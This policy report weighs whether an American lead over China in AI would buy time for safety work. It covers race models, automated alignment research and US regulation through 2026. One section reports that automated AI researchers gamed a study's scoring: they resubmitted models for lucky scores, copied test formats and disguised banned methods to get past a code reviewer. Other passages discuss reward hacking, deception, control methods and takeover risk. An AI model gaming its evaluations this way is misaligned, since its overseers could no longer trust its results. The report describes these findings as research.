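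Rivalry with China could still have influenced how much companies invested in these methods. Neither Epoch AI nor METR tried to separate its effect from that of revenue or domestic competition. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a race policy, normal competition would keep development going while companies took more time to test their systems. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also suggest that some companies use the race as an excuse for neglecting safety. If so, those companies' statements about China aren't reliable evidence of what drives them.

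Even without a measurement, we can work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose again that the US is 36 months from the dangerous level at its normal pace, and that rivalry with China accounts for some of that pace.

| How much faster rivalry with China makes the US | Time to the dangerous level without that rivalry | Time gained by ending it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.8 months | 1.8 months |
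| 10% | 39.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 43.2 months | 7.2 months |

Rivalry with China would have to speed up American progress by about 20% to take away as much time as the entire current lead provides. The true effect is probably smaller, because American companies have strong reasons to compete with one another anyway. Ending the rivalry would gain only a third as much time if the dangerous level were 12 months away. Critics of the race who persuade Washington to stop talking about China, but leave competition between American companies as it is, will therefore probably gain less time than they hope.

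However, the past effect of rivalry may be a poor guide to the future. A national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could speed up development much more than the policies of the past few years have. There might be good military reasons for such a programme, but the wider lead wouldn't count as extra time for safety work.

Fear of China may also do more to prevent a slowdown than to speed up development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. If the leading companies are willing to slow down together, rules that apply to all of them could deal with much of the domestic competition. China would then be a bigger obstacle to slowing down than its effect on the current pace suggests, because no American rule can make Chinese companies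 slow down.

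## What extra time yields for safety research

A slowdown might give the US about ten extra months, or four or five if the US kept some of its lead over China. How much those months would reduce the risk depends on what safety researchers could do with them. People also disagree about whether a month of delay is worth more now or just before AI reaches the dangerous level.

### Half as long with each model

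In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that safety research depends on restraint. If a race doubles the pace of AI development, companies replace each generation of models twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their own work. They make less progress on safety at every level of capability, and know less by the time AI becomes dangerous. A race also encourages companies to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities, which reduces how much safety work they do each month.

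They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a company that can stop development. They borrow a framework from Carlsmith, in which development is safe while a company's models stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research extends this range, and evaluations help the company detect when a model is about to leave it. But a company that can't stop gains little from finding this out. The same problem affects audits for hidden objectives and methods of controlling untrustworthy models, since the control methods work only up to a certain level of capability.

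This second argument gives a clear reason to want a lead, because a developer with months to spare can act on a bad test result. The first is less certain because it assumes that only speed changes. Researchers can keep studying an old model after its successor appears, and some of what they learn will apply to the new one. Faster development also gives them better models sooner, although at the slower pace they would have had those models too, and for twice as long.

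### Why later months may be worth more

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, but first explain why its supporters think safety research needs the most capable models. Researchers have to learn how to align systems that match or surpass people in many fields, and results from weaker systems may not apply. Capable models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems. On this view, slowing down early mostly delays the models that would make safety research productive.

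The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* says he expects rapid safety progress once researchers have the actual system to study, followed by diminishing returns. The pause might last weeks or months.

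Bostrom's calculation considers the interests of people alive today, who may die before they benefit from advanced AI if it comes late. This leads him to accept even high probabilities of catastrophe in many cases. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Saving a pause for the end can make sense without Bostrom's focus on people alive today, but anyone who also gives weight to future generations would probably want a longer pause.

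An example with invented figures shows how much the timing of a pause could matter. Suppose the US is 24 months from the dangerous level at its normal pace, and a month of safety research doubles in value with every 12 months of capabilities progress. A month's research is worth one unit today and four units just before the dangerous level. With no pause, researchers would complete about 52 units. The table adds a four-month pause at different points.

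| When the US pauses for four months | Value of a month's research | Research added | Increase over no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 unit | 4 units | 8% |
| Halfway to the dangerous level | 2 units | 8 units | 15% |
| Just before the dangerous level | 4 units | 16 units | 31% |

The late pause yields four times as much as the early one. If better models did not make research more productive, a four-month pause would add 17% whenever it came.

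Under the same assumptions, a leader could gain by arriving early only if it then waited long enough. At twice the normal pace, the US would reach the edge of the dangerous level in 12 months with 26 units of research instead of 52, the halving that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Each month of waiting would then add four units, so the US would have to wait six and a half months to make up the loss. If it waited the full 12 months it had saved, it would have 74 units, about 40% more than at the normal pace. If it waited only three months, it would have 38, about a quarter less than at the normal pace.

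Hurrying therefore helps safety research only if the leader stops at the right point and waits long enough, even though its models would then be more valuable than ever. At twice the normal pace, a company that recognised the danger a month late would have made two months' worth of normal progress past that point.

Models just short of the dangerous level also have to be safe enough to work with. The plan in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a scenario in which developers accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages, so that they have more time to make it safe to hand the work over to AI. But if methods for controlling models fail before that point, waiting until then to pause would probably bring a substantial risk of an AI takeover along the way. Pausing a few months earlier might then be better, even if researchers learned less in each month of the pause.

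Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a playbook for an imaginary AI company called Magma, also leaves the pause until late. Magma would advance its capabilities aggressively while preparing its safety work, and might then join a long, coordinated pause once AI was speeding up research. A company that starts hiring staff and designing experiments only when the pause begins will waste some of its most valuable months.

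### Estimates of how much time reduces the risk

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if AI companies used an extra year or two to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". According to The Indian Express, he would spend the time on alignment, testing, running AI companies more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests he thinks more time to study them would be useful.

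He did not say how large the risk is or how far it would fall. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, he thinks the chance would still be perhaps 20%. He would expect it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and thinks this scenario is unlikely.

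The difference between 40% and 20% doesn't measure what three months are worth, because the lower figure also assumes that a company he regards as relatively careful is in the lead. If the estimate for the longer lead means that two or three years would reduce the risk from 20% to 5%, then 21 to 33 additional months remove 15 percentage points, or about a half to three-quarters of a point per month. At that rate, a four-month slowdown would reduce the risk by two or three points. This is a modest share of the total risk, but it would justify a large economic cost if the alternative is losing control of AI permanently.

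Greenblatt is less confident than Amodei that lessons from current models will apply to much more capable ones. If AI systems automate AI research, they might make many years' worth of progress in one year and arrive at very different designs. Extra time would be most useful during that period, but also hardest to obtain. He points out that if progress were already extremely fast, even cutting the compute for capabilities to a fifth or a tenth might not gain many months. But democracies with a large advantage in compute could use only as much compute for capabilities as their rival does and put the rest into safety. They would then do far more safety research each month, even if they gained few extra months.

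Even the longest likely lead might be too short. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last. More researchers, human or AI, could not shorten such work by dividing it up. If alignment does need this, a seven-month lead would cover 2% to 6% of the time required, and only a very long pause would be enough.

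Bostrom suggests that progress would come in a short burst, which implies nearly the opposite. If the value of research halved every two months during a pause, the first four months would produce three-quarters of what an endless pause could. A lead of the present size would then be very useful. No company has paused just below the dangerous level of capability, so all of these estimates are judgements, even the numerical ones.

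### What automated researchers have achieved

Experiments provide some evidence of how fast AI can do safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), complying with harmful requests written to get around safeguards, and reward hacking (exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing what the user wants).

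Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the researchers shared the results before trying again. They were not allowed to train the model on the test questions or on outputs from Claude or any stronger model. Another copy of Claude checked their code for violations before each run.

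For each failure, the model took three to five tests. Each test's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that improved from 60% to 90% scored 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one test. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

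Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further check.

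Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking a little over six hours on average. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training itself, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the automated researchers with a human idea did not improve their results.

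The comparison favours the automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the humans, the automated researchers could test their ideas and try again. Each automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that on deception the automated methods closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average across six people's ideas. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one.

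Another experiment was closer to what companies might do near the dangerous level, when a model would have to help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

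If that result held for alignment in general, a few days might replace a large part of a company's usual safety training. But Chen and colleagues tested only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of less than two months at the recent rate of progress. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable successor.

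Most of the methods were improvements on published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used an existing approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This work is useful, but there may be no published technique or test yet for the failures that matter most near the dangerous level. Chen and colleagues first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title better describes what they showed because it covers only well-characterized failures.

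### Can automated safety work keep up?

A plan that relies on a short lead needs safety research to speed up about as much as capabilities research does. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't. Their automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and the tests were ready. But feedback on capabilities is easier to get than feedback on more serious failures, which may appear only when an AI system has been working on its own for days and may take many such runs to see reliably.

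Anthropic's six-week training delay is long enough to run 21 of these 48-hour searches one after another. If each idea instead needed a three-day test, there would be time for only 14 rounds of testing. A company could use more chips to test more ideas in each round, but it would still have only 14 chances to learn from the results and try something better.

Such waits would hold back safety research relative to capabilities research even if AI helped both equally. Suppose waiting takes up half the time in a typical safety project and a fifth of the time in a capabilities project, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Safety research would then go 1.8 times as fast, and capabilities research 3.6 times as fast. The true proportions are unknown, and capabilities researchers also have to wait for long training runs. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments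 will succeed, which would reduce the number of long tests. Companies could also give safety researchers a larger share of their compute.

People also need time to check the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies of automated research runs at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often got a biased or mistaken idea of what had happened. The models sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

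Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the automated researcher resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it created training data that copied the format of the tests, or disguised a banned method to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But these systems didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and a more capable one that did might succeed.

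Automated research could mislead people even if the AI systems were honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and may offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Copies of a model share the same training and may all make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent human researchers. A company could end its pause with thousands of results and too much confidence that its model was safe.

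Automated researchers may also be able to help with this. The case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research* is that they can do a huge amount of work on the checks themselves, including developing better ways to supervise AI systems and to catch ones that are secretly working against their developers. But that work is harder to trust if the automated researchers might be working against their developers too.

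After an earlier experiment, Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical for problems whose results a computer can score, and that the main difficulty was becoming the design of good tests. The August study supports this, because when the automated researchers worked to improve their score on only one test, their methods didn't work on others. Companies that hope to use a late pause well therefore need to design many tests beforehand, including tests for failures that present models barely show, and they can start now with the models they have.

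### Work that takes calendar time

Some preparations would take months or years even with unlimited AI labour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligned models would not by themselves keep powerful AI from people who want to misuse it, produce a US–China agreement that removed the temptation to start a preventive war, or stop competition from pushing people to hand ever more power to AI systems. These problems need laws, institutions and negotiations. AI can help people deliberate, but legislatures and the public still need time to understand a proposal and argue about it. A race also encourages secrecy, which leaves both with less information.

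Amodei makes the same point about speed, and compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. For this kind of work, when AI becomes dangerous matters more than how capable models are before then. In the earlier example, institutions would have the same 24 months if the US hurried and then waited, but 12 if it hurried and didn't wait.

Security is also urgent, because a late pause would leave a company holding a model just short of the dangerous level for months while China had a strong incentive to steal it. On a common five-level security scale, where the highest level means protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company to level four or five.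 If better security takes 18 months to build, the company has to start at least 18 months before the pause.

Work on laws, security and the design of tests needs to start early, and most of it can begin without slowing AI development. Research on the models themselves probably gains more from a delay near the end, provided that someone is willing to stop. If the US can delay by only four or five months in total, it makes sense to save most of that time for the end. But if the government also puts off the preparations, it would reach the pause with a model that China could steal and too few tests to run on it.

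## What race models predict about leaders and safety

A developer that is months ahead decides whether to use that time for safety partly based on what it expects its rival to do. Economists and political scientists study this decision with race models, simplified games in which players compete to develop a technology. Each model specifies the players, their possible choices, and what each player gains or loses from every outcome. The researcher then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

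A race model can show what would have to be true for the US to slow down if it had a longer lead. Its results follow from its assumptions, so it can't prove that the US would do so.

### A lead as room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

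Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. Accepting defeat gives it s(1 − e). The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can choose without losing is

s = Δ / e,

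or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. A wider lead allows more caution, as supporters of a US lead argue. But this assumes that enmity stays the same while the lead grows. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| Case | Lead | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wider lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
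| Wider lead, more enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

The US could end up less careful than before if it widened its lead with measures that made China much more hostile. A wider lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Here, only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to take a risk to overtake the leader.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's skill than when nobody knows anyone's, including their own. Suppose there are two teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any skill levels, both choose a safety of 0.5. If both know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A leader that knows the gap can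 be careful when it is far ahead but cuts safety when the race is close, and close races are more common than wide leads when skill is assigned at random.

The weakest assumption is that each team chooses only once. A country that slows down can speed up again if its rival approaches, and the rival can respond too. The model also leaves out how long the race takes, so a lead gained by accelerating counts the same as one gained by holding the follower back.

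### When the follower cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over many rounds. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In each round, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version that the state understands better carries less risk, and a state at the top level can deploy without risk. The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, but both receive −1 if there is a disaster.

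A simplified calculation shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits. Let its enmity, e, be how bad it considers losing to its rival, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. Deploying now would cause a disaster with probability d, and would end the race, by victory or disaster, with probability p. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −d − (1 − p)e, so the follower deploys if e × p is greater than d. If d is 11% and p is 50%, it deploys if e is greater than 0.22. If it caught up first, it might be able to deploy an equally powerful system with only a 1% risk of disaster.

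Stafford and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full model, for some ranges of risk and speed of progress. When both enmity and the follower's chance of ending the race are high, an uneven race is more dangerous than a level one. The leader may also take more risk, to win before the follower causes a disaster. When enmity is lower or the follower is less capable, the follower waits, and a level race is more dangerous. If enmity is low enough, nobody takes any risk.

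A follower that is very far behind gives up because it has so little chance of winning, and the overall risk is often lowest then. Widening a narrow lead between hostile rivals could therefore increase the danger at first and reduce it only once the follower has no realistic chance. China is about seven months behind, and its models beat American ones on some coding tests, so it looks more like a follower that could still win than one that would give up.

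Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful available version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back from using it. If safety research cuts that chance to just under 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then lower that risk. A few months of safety research during a US lead could therefore do harm if it made a dangerous system seem just safe enough to use.

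Lower enmity never increased the risk in the model, so Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to change the gap between the great powers. Their weakest assumption for this report's question is that research advances at a fixed rate. The model therefore covers hasty deployment but not a state's choice to speed up or slow down its research.

### When both sides slow down

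In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from pausing to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the best model is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China.

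In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever the best model is ahead of safety. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that paces itself to stay level with safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. If λ is below this figure, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because racing is more profitable even after allowing for the risk. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. If λ is above this higher figure, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival races, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

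With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing becomes possible when λ reaches 0.5, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when λ exceeds 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.75, these thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up less speed. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier in this model, which is more encouraging than the result for deployment in the model of two states.

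When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader either gives up its whole lead by slowing down to let the follower catch up, or keeps racing. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a leader that starts level with safety, using λ = 0.9, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, in line with one of their examples. The values are multiples of the leader's initial rate of profit.

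| Lead | Value of slowing until the follower catches up | Value of racing forever | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Slow down |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Slow down |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Race |

In this model, a wide lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, because being ahead is profitable throughout the race and a leader with a wide lead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. If λ were above 1, the leader would slow down however wide its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a wide lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, because only winning matters in its model and a leader can use up its whole lead on safety without losing anything.

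The US has reasons to want both to finish first and to be ahead along the way. A government that thinks the first country to build very powerful AI gains permanent dominance mostly cares about finishing first. But companies earn revenue from having the best model now, and a military may value each year of superiority. The more the US benefits from being ahead along the way, the less a wider lead will make it slow down.

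Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens when firms keep new models hidden before releasing them. At moderate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing because each knows that if it races, the other will too. A long delay weakens this threat, since a cheating firm can build a large lead before its rival finds out. With the figures used in the table, a firm gains by cheating once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time, which is long enough to add 0.3 units of capability in secret. The delay makes no difference at high levels of risk, where firms can sustain pacing regardless, or at low levels, where they can't sustain it at all.

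Visibility therefore helps here, although it increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, where players choose only once and so can't reward restraint or punish cheating. The US and China can watch and respond to each other over years, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point. It also shows a drawback of longer holds before release, since Chinese officials couldn't easily tell a real slowdown from a hidden advance.

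The model's weakest assumption, when applied to the US and China, is that both players have the same top speed, so a follower can always catch a leader that slows down. China is short of compute and relies on drafting behind the US, so the US could probably slow down for longer, and lose less by doing so, than a leader in this model.

### How much the prize adds

Competition could make companies race because they want to win or because they ignore the harm that their speed could cause to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these causes with a model of three companies. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on improving capabilities, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe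 at any company destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that reaches the more advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning it.

Each company weighs a month's delay against the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. It accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

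where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule set the pace for all the companies, the reduction would only have to exceed r, because nobody would fall behind and the rule would take account of the harm to everyone.

With Gan's figures, a racing company requires an 8.3% reduction for each month of delay, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Of the 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to other companies, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The next table shows how this affects the length of the period and the chance of catastrophe.

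| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if companies already take full account of the harm their own research could cause, removing the contest closes only a further 39% of the original gap. No single percentage describes the contest's effect, because the contest and companies' failure to account fully for that harm multiply each other. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

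The row with the 12-month limit is the most relevant to a national lead. If competition with China limited American companies to a year of extra delay, a common rule would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, though most of the benefit of a common rule would require years more delay. Restraint by one company achieves far less. If it slows to the pace that the unlimited rule would set, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

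All three companies start level in Gan's model, but the same formula for the prize gives a rough estimate of how a lead would change the pressure to hurry. When the companies are level, arriving a month earlier adds 2.5% to a company's expected value by improving its odds. The gain is 2.35% for a company seven months ahead of two level rivals, 2.1% with a 12-month lead and 1.3% with a 24-month lead. A seven-month lead would therefore remove only about 6% of this pressure, and a two-year lead about half.

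If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by racing, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. By drafting behind US companies, China gets some of their findings after a delay, so blocking drafting could make racing more rewarding as well as widen the US lead. This is only a possibility, because Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals.

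The weakest part of the model is κ, its unmeasured estimate of how much arriving first matters. Gan assumed that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose κ to match. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan acknowledges that the large role of the prize is therefore partly built into the calculation. The claim that a common rule works much better than one company's restraint depends less on the exact numbers.

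### Whether greater danger deters anyone

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that greater danger does not deter a race. In Tan's model, two countries decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let q be the chance that it is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of deploying it, and D the harm that each country suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first has an expected payoff of qV − (1 − q)D − I, and the other has −(1 − q)D. Each country faces the same expected harm whether it goes first or second, so it prefers to go first whenever qV is greater than I, however large D is.

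Suppose I is 1, D is 100 and q is 50%. A country will deploy first to win any prize worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range from 2 to 102 the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the upper limit rises while the lower limit stays at 2.

The disagreement is about what happens when a country waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting avoids none of the harm. In the model of two firms, slowing down reduces the danger, and the rival may slow down too. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint by both sides is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, when it isn't yet settled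 that the rival will accelerate.

Tan's assumption is too pessimistic for a leader whose rival is many months from having a system to deploy, as Tan largely accepts. If the leader learns from reliable monitoring that the rival is far behind, it can return to weighing the downsides of deployment and put safety first. But the follower may also learn from monitoring that the leader is about to succeed, and deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits, which would make losing less damaging.

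Believing that your rival is careless also increases the pressure to go first. If a country thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, Tan adds D times that difference to the value of deploying first. In the example above, a difference of one percentage point is worth 1, which equals the entire cost of deployment, so the country would go first for any prize, however small. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers are less careful, the US has a reason to hurry as well as a reason to want a lead.

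### What the models imply for the US and China

None of these models supports the idea that a wider lead always makes the leader more careful. A lead so wide that the follower has no realistic chance is usually safer than a moderate one, mainly because the follower stops taking risks to catch up. Widening the US lead from seven months to 12 might not be enough to make China stop, and by the calculation above it would only slightly reduce the pressure on the US to hurry. A two-year lead would do more, provided the US thought the danger serious enough to give up some of the benefits of being ahead, and the measures used to build the lead didn't make China much more hostile.

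Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. If they are very hostile, a tie can be safer than a race with a capable follower slightly behind. If they are moderately hostile, the follower is more likely to wait, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. To know which case applies, we would need to know how hostile the rivals are, how much harm they expect to share, and how well they can see each other's progress.

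None of these papers measures enmity between the US and China. Stafford and colleagues try a range of values for it to see how the results change. Trade restrictions and speeches are evidence of hostility, but they don't show how much risk of catastrophe either government would accept to avoid losing.

Estimates of the shared harm are judgements, and they vary widely. Gan uses figures of 75% and 25%, and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. The two governments' behaviour depends more on their own beliefs about the danger than on researchers' beliefs. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that if both governments think the danger is small, they will race, even if they are wrong about the danger.

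Of these inputs, visible progress comes closest to being measured. Public tests roughly measure the gap between released models, but each country would need to see the other's unreleased models to tell whether the other was really slowing down.

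## What governments and companies have done with the lead

American developers have been ahead of Chinese ones for as long as anyone has measured the gap, so there is some evidence of how a leader behaves. If a lead makes caution easier, American governments should have regulated AI more readily when the lead looked comfortable, and American companies should have been willing to slow down. This is only a partial test, because the lead has rarely come near the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

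### Federal policy

Events in 2023 best fit the claim that a lead improves governance. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured between US and Chinese models, 14 months, probably dates from after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But ChatGPT had recently made AI a political issue, which may explain the order better than the size of the lead.

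President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to drop rules that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Transformer reports. Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

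The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the US is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster and discouraging states from regulating AI. It also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models, but it does not propose giving the government power to hold back a dangerous model.

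In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the ban the US would lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. He again argued that American companies had to be free of such rules to win. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted.

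In September 2026, Trump also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, days after saying the US would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei welcomed it, saying it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But thezvi writes that the companies have not delivered that access in full, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

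The size of the lead explains little of the change in US policy. Measured in months, the lead changed only modestly between early 2025 and late 2026, while the administration went from revoking federal rules to fighting state ones and then to a voluntary accord. AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer before the accord, and those attacks probably did more to bring it about than any change in the lead.

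However, one administration's record can't show how every government would behave. Several of Trump's officials doubt that artificial general intelligence is near, and Transformer reports that Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. People with those views have little reason to use even a long lead for safety work. A government that took the danger more seriously might act differently with the same seven-month lead.

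### The states went ahead anyway

Opponents of state regulation also cited competition with China. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, though the veto doesn't show how much that warning influenced him.

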